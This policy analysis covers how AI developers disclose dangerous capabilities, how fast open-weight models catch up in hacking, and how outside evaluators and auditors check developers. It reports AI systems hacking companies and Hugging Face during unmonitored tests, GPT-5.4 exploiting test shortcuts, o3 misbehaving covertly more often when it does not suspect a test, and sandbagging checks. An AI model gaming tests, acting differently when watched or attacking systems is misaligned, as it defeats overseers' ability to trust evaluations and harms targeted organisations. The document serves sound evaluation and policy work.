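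At a briefing in Washington on September 29, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, warned about how AI companies use their models internally. Chan said companies often run models internally without safeguards and without much safety testing, according to Gioino (2026), *'We can't trust them completely'*. He thought this might have contributed to recent incidents, though he didn't name any. He also suggested that the evaluations companies publish before releasing a model may not reflect how they have used it themselves.

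OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged running models without their usual protections. OpenAI did so in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic said in July that Claude models had hacked three companies during tests run without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions. A company can still monitor a model when a test requires turning off refusals. A system card that describes only the public version's protections doesn't cover the risk from testing models without them.

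Companies still time most of their reporting to release dates, which gives them a clear deadline but leaves out the weeks or months of internal use before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The other companies disclosed even less about how outside tests related to internal use. A shelved model such as GPT-6.1 Astra may never get a system card.

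Tying reports to releases can also make the reports worse, because staff are under pressure to finish them quickly while the rest of the company waits to launch. Reports on a fixed schedule would avoid this, and California already requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. But a quarterly report may come nearly three months after staff begin using a much more capable model. Companies would therefore also need to report promptly whenever an internal model was much more capable than anything they had released.

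### Four failures that look alike

A company may publish nothing useful about a danger because it ran no test, ran a weak one, withheld the result or described the result too vaguely. Each of these failures needs a different remedy.

| What went wrong | What outsiders see | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The company ran no test | No result | A log of tests that someone outside can inspect |
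| The test was weak | A reassuring result | A full account of the method, or a better test by someone with access |
| The company withheld the result | No result | The same log, with a deadline for reporting |
| The report was too vague | A general statement | Rules on what every report must include |

A company can remove doubt about whether it ran a test by saying that it didn't. Anthropic listed its methods for testing Opus 4.7 for biological and chemical risks, so readers could see that it had not run an uplift trial. DeepSeek's report on V4 didn't mention dangerous-capability tests, so readers can't tell whether the company ran any. Outsiders learned of unpublished results for Grok 4 only because Hendrycks said they existed.

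Vague reporting is the easiest of the four problems to fix. Meta could have made its sentence about Llama 3.1 far more useful, without helping anyone make a weapon, by naming the version it tested, saying whether safeguards were on, and giving a score with something to compare it to.

A weak test is harder to detect, because the report on it can look complete. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for presenting test results in a common format, warns that developers could treat a high score for complete documentation as proof of good testing. An expert reader might suspect a weak test from the description of the method, but confirming it usually requires enough access to the model to run a stronger test.

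## Does a warning leave enough time to build defences?

For hacking, a prompt warning probably gives defenders enough time to fix their most important software, but not enough for all its users to install the fixes. For biological weapons, the time is probably too short unless governments start preparing before a developer confirms the danger. Open-weight models have recently matched the hacking ability of closed ones within about four to seven months, and a second closed model can match it much sooner.

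### The adaptation buffer

The case for early disclosure assumes that a dangerous ability will eventually spread, and that defenders can use the time before it does. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this time an "adaptation buffer". It starts when the most advanced models gain the ability and ends when models that anyone can get have it too. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

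Toner begins by pointing out that training the best model becomes more expensive every year, while matching any fixed level of ability becomes cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Running a model of a given ability also takes less hardware over time. Toner says an ability that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the delay at a year or less.

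A government can follow the most advanced models by watching a few companies with enormous data centres. But to keep a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from every criminal, it has to watch more people each year as the cost falls. Toner thinks that trying to do this indefinitely would fail and damage freedom. She would rather accept that the ability will spread and use the time before then to prepare.

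She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide access, as they already do when they keep their newest models closed. They can also recognise the danger earlier, for example by running uplift trials. Self-disclosure helps with the second, since it lets defenders start when the developer recognises a dangerous capability instead of when attackers use it.

Toner doesn't promise that this will work. Progress may be so fast that several dangers arrive together, and some defences may be too hard to build in time. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. This is a realistic worry, because giving GPT-4 Turbo better tools greatly improved its results in the Naptime project. Toner also limits the argument to misuse by people, and is less confident that adaptation would protect against AI systems that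 escape human control.

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to decide what to do with the time. They describe adaptation as a cycle, and call a society's capacity to carry it out "resilience". They sort the possible measures by the point at which each one interrupts an attack. For AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure, their examples include:

- avoiding the attack, through international agreements on bringing attackers to justice
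- defending against it, with AI tools for protecting networks and arrangements for sharing information
- remedying the damage, with spare capacity in the infrastructure, plans for rapid repair and compensation

A power company can start adding spare capacity and making repair plans without a warning about any particular model, because these help against many kinds of attack. It needs a specific warning mostly for defence, because it has to know which weaknesses an attacker could now find.

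### How far behind are open-weight models?

Several researchers have measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined the lag in hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated the lag in general ability in May and in hacking in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise the October estimate in *The Epoch Brief*. Raschka (2026) compared the general ability of open and closed models on December 3 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

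| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Nearly 7 months for the best open-weight model |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, with several tests combined | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days for the best open-weight model |

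AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from those a technically minded beginner could manage to those that need an expert. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as two closed models from February, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. It got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November, in the 32-step simulated attack on a company network. AISI has few simulated networks, so it gives this second result less weight. It also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or couldn't keep a long task going.

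Epoch estimates general ability with an index that combines many tests into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, the researchers took the best open-weight model available and measured the lag since the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, they recalculated the scores many times from resampled test results. Their rule favours open-weight models, because one counted as level if it came out ahead in as few as 5 percent of the recalculations. When they instead required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

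For October's hacking estimate, Epoch used a version of the index that covers only cybersecurity. Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

These differences in method probably explain much of the spread in the results. AISI counted from the release of the closed model to the release of the open-weight one. Epoch's October figure is longer because it counts back from October, some weeks after GLM-5.3 became available. Under the stricter rule, Epoch's figures for general ability and hacking are about the same, so there is little reason to conclude that hacking ability spreads more slowly than other abilities.

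AISI's way of counting suits defenders best, because they need to know how long after a closed model's release attackers will be able to download an equivalent. Its figure may be slightly too long, since it made no special effort to bring out the open-weight models' full ability. Epoch's general figure may be too short, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and because the leading companies don't release all their best models. The lag has also changed since AISI measured 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

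In July, AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gave a partial answer by December. It reports that Moonshot's model matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks, although neither completed the hardest one. Moonshot published the weights in November, about five months after the closed model appeared. Removing security-related material from the training evidently did not stop Moonshot's model from catching up.

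### How much time is left over?

The lag alone doesn't show whether defenders have enough time. They may hear about a closed model before its release, and they need time to put defences in place. A simple sum combines the three:

spare time = lag + head start − time needed to install defences

The head start is the time from when defenders learn of the danger to when the closed model is released. If they learn of it after the release, the head start is negative.

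Suppose the developer tells defenders one month before release, and they need six months to repair their systems. With a lag of four months, the spare time is 4 + 1 − 6 = −1 month, so attackers can download a comparable model a month before the repairs are complete. With a lag of seven months, the spare time is 7 + 1 − 6 = 2 months, so defenders finish two months before attackers can download one. The lags of four and seven months are the ends of AISI's range, but the other inputs here and in the table are illustrative.

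| Illustrative case | Head start | Time to install defences | Spare time, 4-month lag | Spare time, 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 1 month | 6 months | −1 month | 2 months |
| Warning comes a month after release | −1 month | 6 months | −3 months | 0 months |
| Quicker repairs | 1 month | 3 months | 2 months | 5 months |
| Slow biological defences | 1 month | 24 months | −19 months | −16 months |

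Some software companies had roughly a one-month head start with Mythos Preview. Developers could lengthen it by testing earlier in training or waiting longer before release. But in the basic example, halving the repair time helps as much as three extra months of warning. Funding faster repairs may therefore do as much good as improving disclosure rules.

A warning is still useful when it leaves too little time to finish every repair. Defenders complete repairs throughout the warning period, and sensible ones start with the systems whose failure would do most harm. If they are a month short, the last systems to be repaired are exposed for about a month, whereas every system would have been exposed for much longer without any warning.

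The sum is also too optimistic because it assumes that attackers have to wait for an open-weight model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and AISI counts both among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. Replacing the lag in the basic example with half a month gives a shortfall of four and a half months.

That would overstate the danger from GPT-5.5, since OpenAI can filter requests, watch for misuse and ban users. But the first developer's caution then protects defenders only as far as the second developer's safeguards hold. A company might give defenders six months with its model, but a rival could sell a similar one to the public after two weeks.

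### What do defenders have to do?

To fix a software flaw, somebody has to find it, write a repair, check that the repair breaks nothing else, and release it. Then everyone who runs the software has to install the new version. AI models have made finding flaws much faster. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had an early version of Mythos Preview. Its paper *The zero-days are numbered* says that work with an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, led to 22 security fixes in one Firefox release. The first examination with Mythos Preview led to 271 in another release soon afterwards.

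Few defenders can act on a warning as easily as Mozilla, which controls its own code and regularly sends updates to its users. A hospital may depend on equipment whose manufacturer no longer supplies updates, or may be unable to switch off a machine that patients need. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Papadatos, who opposes releasing dangerous capabilities openly, argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The article also gives some support to the case for open release, since Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Open-weight models therefore also help defenders who would otherwise have nothing comparable.

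Biological defence takes longer because much of it is physical. Toner, who says she is no expert in the field, lists several possible measures:

- screening orders for synthetic DNA
- developing vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many pathogens
- stockpiling protective equipment
- expanding systems that detect outbreaks

Screening could probably start fairly quickly, since the companies that make DNA already handle every order. The other measures need laboratories, factories and trained staff. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were exceptionally fast, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval. With a lag of four to seven months and a one-month head start, a project of that length would finish three to six months late. A warning about an AI model might not even identify a pathogen for scientists to work on.

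A biological attacker with a helpful model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, whereas a hacker can use a working attack immediately. The extra time this gives defenders is hard to estimate, and so is the lag itself, because AISI's measurements cover only hacking.

For biology, an early, uncertain warning may be more useful than a late, well-proven one. Toner thought the buffer for known pathogens had already begun when OpenAI judged that its deep research model was close to helping novices create them. If governments had waited for proof that a novice could succeed, they would have lost much of that time. Acting early risks wasting money on a false alarm, but better outbreak detection and stocks of masks would also help in a natural pandemic.

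### When a warning helps attackers

A warning can shorten the time defenders have to prepare if it tells attackers where to look. This risk led to an emergency in October 2026 involving PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. Security researchers had used AI models to find two critical flaws, and word leaked while PHP's maintainers were still preparing fixes. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed, and organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites.

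The maintainers released the fixes on October 21. Within days, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left unprotected, although SC Media UK found no reports of mass attacks at that point. The researchers had done nothing wrong by looking for the flaws or reporting them privately, but the leak alerted website owners to the danger before they could do much about it.

Even without a leak, attackers can compare the old code with the published fix, work out the flaw, and attack anyone who has not yet updated. This used to take scarce expertise, but AI has made it much easier. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model turned 8 of them into working attacks without help. It also produced 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, without seeing the source code. Anthropic's public models could also build some of these attacks when the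 company switched off their safeguards.

Attackers no longer need a closed model to turn published security fixes into working attacks. Epoch's researchers gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The model built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. The web pages it created could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited them. The researchers ran the tests offline. They could not repeat the result with Google's Chrome, though they thought a stronger model or better instructions might succeed.

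The last stage of repair has therefore become more dangerous. In the basic example, the fixes would be public for part of the six months, and attackers could learn from them while many users were still running the old version. Software makers can reduce this risk by releasing a fix to users as soon as its code becomes visible, and by saying little about what it repairs. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the company ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. It made an exception after its work with Mythos Preview because of the public interest and other software makers' urgent need to act.

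A more general warning reveals much less to attackers. When Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could find flaws in every major operating system, attackers already assumed that such flaws existed, and the announcement did not reveal where most of them were. It may still have encouraged some attackers to look for flaws with other models.

### Was the danger exaggerated?

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open-weight models, doubts that so much depended on the head start. He had argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. In his view, GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and more than a month after its release there was little public sign of unusual harm. He also points out that finding a flaw is only one stage of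 an attack. To use the Firefox attack, for example, a criminal would have to build a malicious page and get people to visit it.

The PHP emergency followed, along with a wave of other serious flaws and reported hacks. At the end of the month, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. He said "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period of repairs, though he still expected people to cope.

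His point that no catastrophe has occurred deserves some weight, since some of the warnings in April were dramatic. But a month is a short time to judge, and GLM-5.3 scored slightly below Mythos Preview on Epoch's hacking index. Defenders may also have limited the harm by using the months since April, partly through Project Glasswing, to fix the most dangerous flaws. The evidence so far doesn't show whether the warning was unnecessary or effective.

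### A clearinghouse for dangerous findings

Defenders can lose much of their head start while people work out whom to tell. In 2024, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposed a clearinghouse for these warnings, before the federal government planned its own for AI cybersecurity. The paper's version would cover biological and other dangers as well as hacking, and would work in four stages.

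1. Somebody reports a finding. This could be the developer, an evaluator working for it, an independent researcher or a government tester. The law would require some reports, and others would be voluntary. An outside researcher would tell both the developer and the clearinghouse.

2. The clearinghouse assesses the report. A coordinator, preferably inside the US government, would judge how urgent it was and pass serious cases to an agency already responsible for that kind of danger. That agency would check the finding.

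3. The agency tells those who can help. For a serious finding it would bring together a working group, which could include other agencies, AI companies, the firms that rent out computing power, and specialists such as DNA manufacturers. The public would learn of the capability later.

4. The defenders act. Agencies and security firms could use the model to find and repair weaknesses. The developer could restrict access or pause the release, and computing firms could refuse to run a dangerous model.

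Assigning agencies their responsibilities before a report arrives may be the most useful part of the plan. In the basic example, a month of argument over who should handle the report would use up the entire head start.

The proposal also identifies legal obstacles that would slow the first two stages. A researcher who discovers that a model can work out nuclear secrets might risk prosecution just for receiving them. Checking a finding could itself be a crime, for instance if the only way to confirm that a model had designed an illegal drug was to make the drug. Companies worry that officials will leak their trade secrets, and that sharing results with competitors will break competition law. In 2024 there was no deadline for reporting, and no way to settle a disagreement between a company and its evaluator about how serious a finding was.

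A clearinghouse would have to decide how widely to share each report. If it tells too few people, some defenders won't start work. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and the PHP emergency showed the harm an early leak can do. The best compromise is probably to tell people in stages, starting with those who can write the repairs. The organisations that will install the repairs would get only a date and a general warning to have staff ready.

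Defenders get a year in the proposal's hypothetical example, but even a well-run clearinghouse would have less time. AISI's figures suggest that an attacker may now be able to download a comparable model after about six months.

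## What can outside evaluators check?

Outside evaluators can check whether a developer tested its model well, and they sometimes find abilities or weaknesses that the developer missed. They are much less able to tell whether a developer is hiding a bad result, because the developer normally decides what they may see, how long they have and which details they may publish.

### Testing, reviewing and auditing

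Outside evaluators can test the model themselves, or they can review how the developer ran its own tests and look for mistakes. They can also audit the company, checking whether its claims are true and its practices sound, including practices that involve no particular model, such as how managers decide on a release.

| Work | What it can catch that a developer's own report may miss | What it can easily miss |
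|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | An ability, or a hole in the safeguards, that the developer's tests did not bring out | Anything that needs more time or access than the evaluator has |
| Reviewing the method | Weak elicitation, faulty test questions, conclusions that the results do not support | Whether the developer really ran the tests as it described them |
| Auditing the company | Favourable results picked out of many, broken internal rules, risky models in internal use | Deliberate concealment, unless the audit is very thorough |

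Outside evaluators can find that a score is too high as well as too low. METR estimates the longest tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes METR's work on GPT-5.4, which at first seemed able to handle tasks of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

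Evaluators can also test models the public has never used. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The study examined the risk that AI agents would misbehave inside the companies, a risk that reports timed to a public release tend to leave out.

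The Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers set up, published an account of outside assessments in August 2025. According to Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, the forum gives these assessments three functions: confirming that a developer's evaluations are sound, testing its safety claims with independent methods, and adding to its capacity to run assessments. The forum wants outside work to complement internal testing, not replace it, which is reasonable because developers know their models best. But all three functions concern evaluations, and a company can run good evaluations and still ignore or withhold the results.

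### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, it asked METR and other outsiders to review its worst-case tests. OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of the study, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. The reviewers then met the researchers to ask questions. In October 2025, METR published an account of its part in the review.

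METR made 17 recommendations and classed 6 as urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted 9. METR lists 8 as implemented in its table, and the ninth may be an urgent recommendation that METR classed as only partly addressed.

| Subject of the recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
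| Other information | 3 | 1 |

METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten human experts on the other three biology tests that METR considered, so a judgment that a model was below the "High" threshold could depend heavily on this one. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version. It also followed METR's recommendation to add training data on faulty laboratory procedures. These changes made the final result more believable, and someone who saw only the finished study would have been too late to request them.

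OpenAI told METR much less about how it decided that a model had reached "High". It first described a holistic process that drew on test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning levels it had fixed before testing. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had set them. METR could therefore check how OpenAI had measured the model's ability, but not whether the result met the thresholds. As a compromise, METR suggested that companies show their thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before testing.

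OpenAI had also limited the review to improvements it could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain. It did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea, or what would happen if someone with more resources than the assumed attacker retrained the model. METR's example is a biology start-up that does major retraining and publishes the result for others to build on. A short deadline makes sense just before a release, but it rules out slower tests that might have found more.

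A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it disclosed one material edit that readers would not otherwise know about. It removed a comparison between the draft and published studies from its discussion of the thresholds because OpenAI considered its drafts confidential.

The review helped OpenAI improve its test and showed the public that the company was keeping its thresholds private. But it was not independent verification, because METR judged the changes largely from what OpenAI told it and from the published study. A company that misreported its experiments could have passed the same review.

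### What more access would add

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things an evaluator needs: access to the model, information about it, and time. Evaluators often get too little of all three.

Outside evaluators can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers. The model can be a helpful-only version or one with the filters switched off, so black-box access may reveal far more than the public service does. Grey-box access adds some view of the model's internal workings and the ability to retrain it on the evaluator's own data. White-box access covers all of the internal workings and gives the evaluator more control over the retraining. An evaluator with only black-box access can't run a full worst-case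 test, because that requires retraining the model.

Grey-box access also makes rare behaviour easier to measure, because the evaluator can see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90). A million attempts by the public would produce it about 100 times. With grey-box access, the evaluator can calculate the chance of that exact answer without waiting for it to appear, but only for answers they have thought of.

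Outside evaluators can interpret their results better with information from the developer. A model may fail a test because it has hidden instructions not to answer, and an evaluator who can read those instructions can check for this. Evaluators can also use details of the training data to judge which dangerous subjects the model may have learned, and compare their results with the developer's own to find disagreements. Companies do not always share their results. In one case, OpenAI only assured METR that its internal findings did not contradict METR's.

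Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is adequate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they can seldom build new ones or repeat those that went wrong. Permission to retrain a model is also of little use if they have no time to prepare the data. But during a longer evaluation, the developer may keep changing the model, and the evaluators may end up describing a version that is never released.

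Charnock and colleagues combine access and information into three levels, which they think could suit different releases:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

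This scale is sensible, but someone has to judge how large a jump in capabilities is before the evaluators begin. If the developer makes that judgment, a model whose capabilities it has underestimated will get too little examination.

### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers and users, gives a further reason to let evaluators examine models' internal workings. Its paper *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that recent models can often detect when they are being tested and may behave better as a result, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it looks.

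Researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages in which the model speculated that it was being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such passages in another condition, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. Evaluators with ordinary black-box access can't make these edits. Even if they can read the reasoning, they may miss that a model has recognised a test, because it may not write this down. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of unwritten awareness in 6.5 percent of cases, while the model mentioned it in 0.8 percent.

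Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same kinds of access as a developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. Apollo would benefit from such a rule, but the argument for it is strong for tests of deception, which measure the model's behaviour.

It is less clear how much the problem affects tests of dangerous capabilities, where the worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. In a test that OpenAI's playbook describes, Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release or cause its developer to remove the ability. The model answered correctly anyway. But in 52 percent of those samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it was aware of being in an alignment test, which is a reason for some caution about this reassuring result.

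### What developers worry about

Developers have good reasons to be careful about the access they give evaluators. An evaluator with a helpful-only model could misuse it, and an evaluator's notes on how to defeat the safeguards could help an attacker. Even the probabilities a model assigns to words can help someone work out parts of its design. An evaluator who works for several companies may also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

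Hurel and colleagues examined these dangers for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google. Their paper draws on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluation groups, government and elsewhere. It covers theft of the model, theft of the knowledge needed to copy it, tampering, ways around the safeguards, accidental leaks, stolen passwords, and access that stays open after the work ends.

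The closest case to outside evaluation came in 2023, when Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without adequate restrictions and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Most of the paper's other examples did not involve evaluators, and it acknowledges that some of its threats are hypothetical. Giving evaluators access carries a real security risk, but there is little public evidence that this risk is greater than the one posed by a developer's own staff and suppliers.

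The paper proposes matching the protections to the access given, with the developer responsible for some and the evaluator for others. The protections follow ordinary security principles, such as giving people only the access their work requires and ending it on a fixed date. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator can often study a model's internal workings while the weights stay on the developer's computers, or can work in the developer's offices. These measures take staff time, and some of the newer technical ones have worked only on small models. Even so, they make the risk of theft a better reason to supervise access than to refuse it.

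Developers also worry about poor outside tests. OpenAI warns in its playbook that whether a model shows an ability at all can depend on the tools and computing power it is given. In one set of simulated cyberattacks, a tenfold increase in the computing allowance improved performance by up to 59 percent, and scores were still rising at the limit. In such cases, OpenAI wants evaluators to say that their results show only the minimum the model can do. It also wants them to state whether they are measuring a model's full ability, comparing models or testing safeguards, and to explain how they checked for cheating, refusals, faulty questions and deliberate underperformance.

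This is good advice, and it applies equally to OpenAI's own reports. OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least one baseline test of its models through Codex, its programming tool. This helps prevent underestimates, as long as evaluators remain free to use other methods.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before the assessors publish. Such a delay protects the public if they have found a weakness in the safeguards, but it mostly protects the company if they have found that managers ignored a warning.

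### A proposal for full audits

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders should examine the whole company. An audit can be right about a company's main public model but miss a riskier one that staff use internally or that the company adapted for a particular customer. Even if the public service is well protected, thieves could still steal the model weights by another route.

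Under the proposal, auditors would examine the models, the computing hardware and how the company makes decisions. They could read incident reports, unredacted safety arguments and records of release decisions, and they could interview staff. Records of computing use would help them check for large training runs that the company had not disclosed. The proposal has four levels of assurance, each giving more confidence in the result than the one before.

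| Level | Length | What it could detect | Rough cost | When it might be feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangers that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in the documents | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months | Negligence, and favourable results picked out of many | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | Most concealment, including large hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
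| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception by a determined company | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues assumed that significant investment would begin soon when they set dates for the two highest levels. They recommend the first level for all frontier developers, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

At the first level in the table, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value and can't detect intentional concealment. At the second, they rerun a sample of the company's tests and compare its policies with its conduct, but they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. The kinds of audit that were feasible when the proposal appeared could expose careless testing and selective reporting, but a company determined to hide a dangerous finding could probably still do so.

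Under the proposal, if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion and say so, as financial auditors do. This would help even at the lower levels, because outsiders would know that the company had refused to show something specific. That would restore some of the pressure on silent firms that the economic theory of disclosure predicts.

### Cost, scarce experts and dependent auditors

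The cost of audits is the easiest objection to answer. The figures are very uncertain, but a company that released six models a year and bought a limited audit of each would pay about $1.8 million to $3.6 million a year. The computing used to train gpt-oss alone would cost about $4 million at rental prices. Delay may matter more to a company than the fee, since waiting a month can hurt it when rivals are close behind. If only the careful companies agree to audits, they lose time to the others, which is an argument for applying the same requirement to all of them.

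An audit may need people who understand AI training, computer security and dangerous pathogens, and few organisations have all of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that one lead auditor take responsibility and hire specialists from elsewhere. Many of the people who know frontier AI best also own shares in the companies that develop it. The proposal would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit, but would let other experts take part if they disclosed their shares. This is a reasonable compromise while experts are scarce, though a bank's auditors would probably not be allowed the same exception.

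The most serious difficulty is that auditors depend on the companies they judge. The auditors of Enron and Wirecard missed enormous frauds at clients whose fees they wanted to keep. Brundage and colleagues would ban payment that depends on the findings, require a waiting period when people move between auditors and AI companies, standardise contracts, and create a public-interest body to inspect the auditors. They don't settle who should pay for audits. They say companies could pay at first, but they call for urgent work on alternatives, and at the third level someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

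Limits on the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client would be hard to apply to AI audits. In other professions, a client often raises concern when it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers, and earned the same from each, would need at least ten clients to stay within 10 percent. Only about a dozen companies have published safety frameworks, so the auditor would have to serve nearly all of them, take on other kinds of work, or accept a looser limit.

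Evaluators would still depend on developers even if they took no fee. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack unpaid, yet still worried that a harsh report might discourage future invitations. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will. METR discloses these social ties, and also that it works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that others have attacked evaluators for their links to the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned with dangers from AI.

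Gyges is right that evaluators invited by a company lack a regulator's authority, but they can still publish something the company would have left out, as METR did with OpenAI's undisclosed thresholds. METR also reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in February 2026. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), it drew on passages missing from the public version and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that covered changes it expected Anthropic to make, so readers can see how METR's opinion developed.

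### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators access like that of its own employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same. More than 100 researchers and others then signed an open letter on what would make such arrangements credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators who keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and can describe their methods, findings, access and terms. It also calls for each company to use several evaluators and let them disagree in public.

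By mid-October a METR team had begun work with this kind of access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR will publish its results. Anthropic says it can't make everything public because some details would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets. It therefore wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

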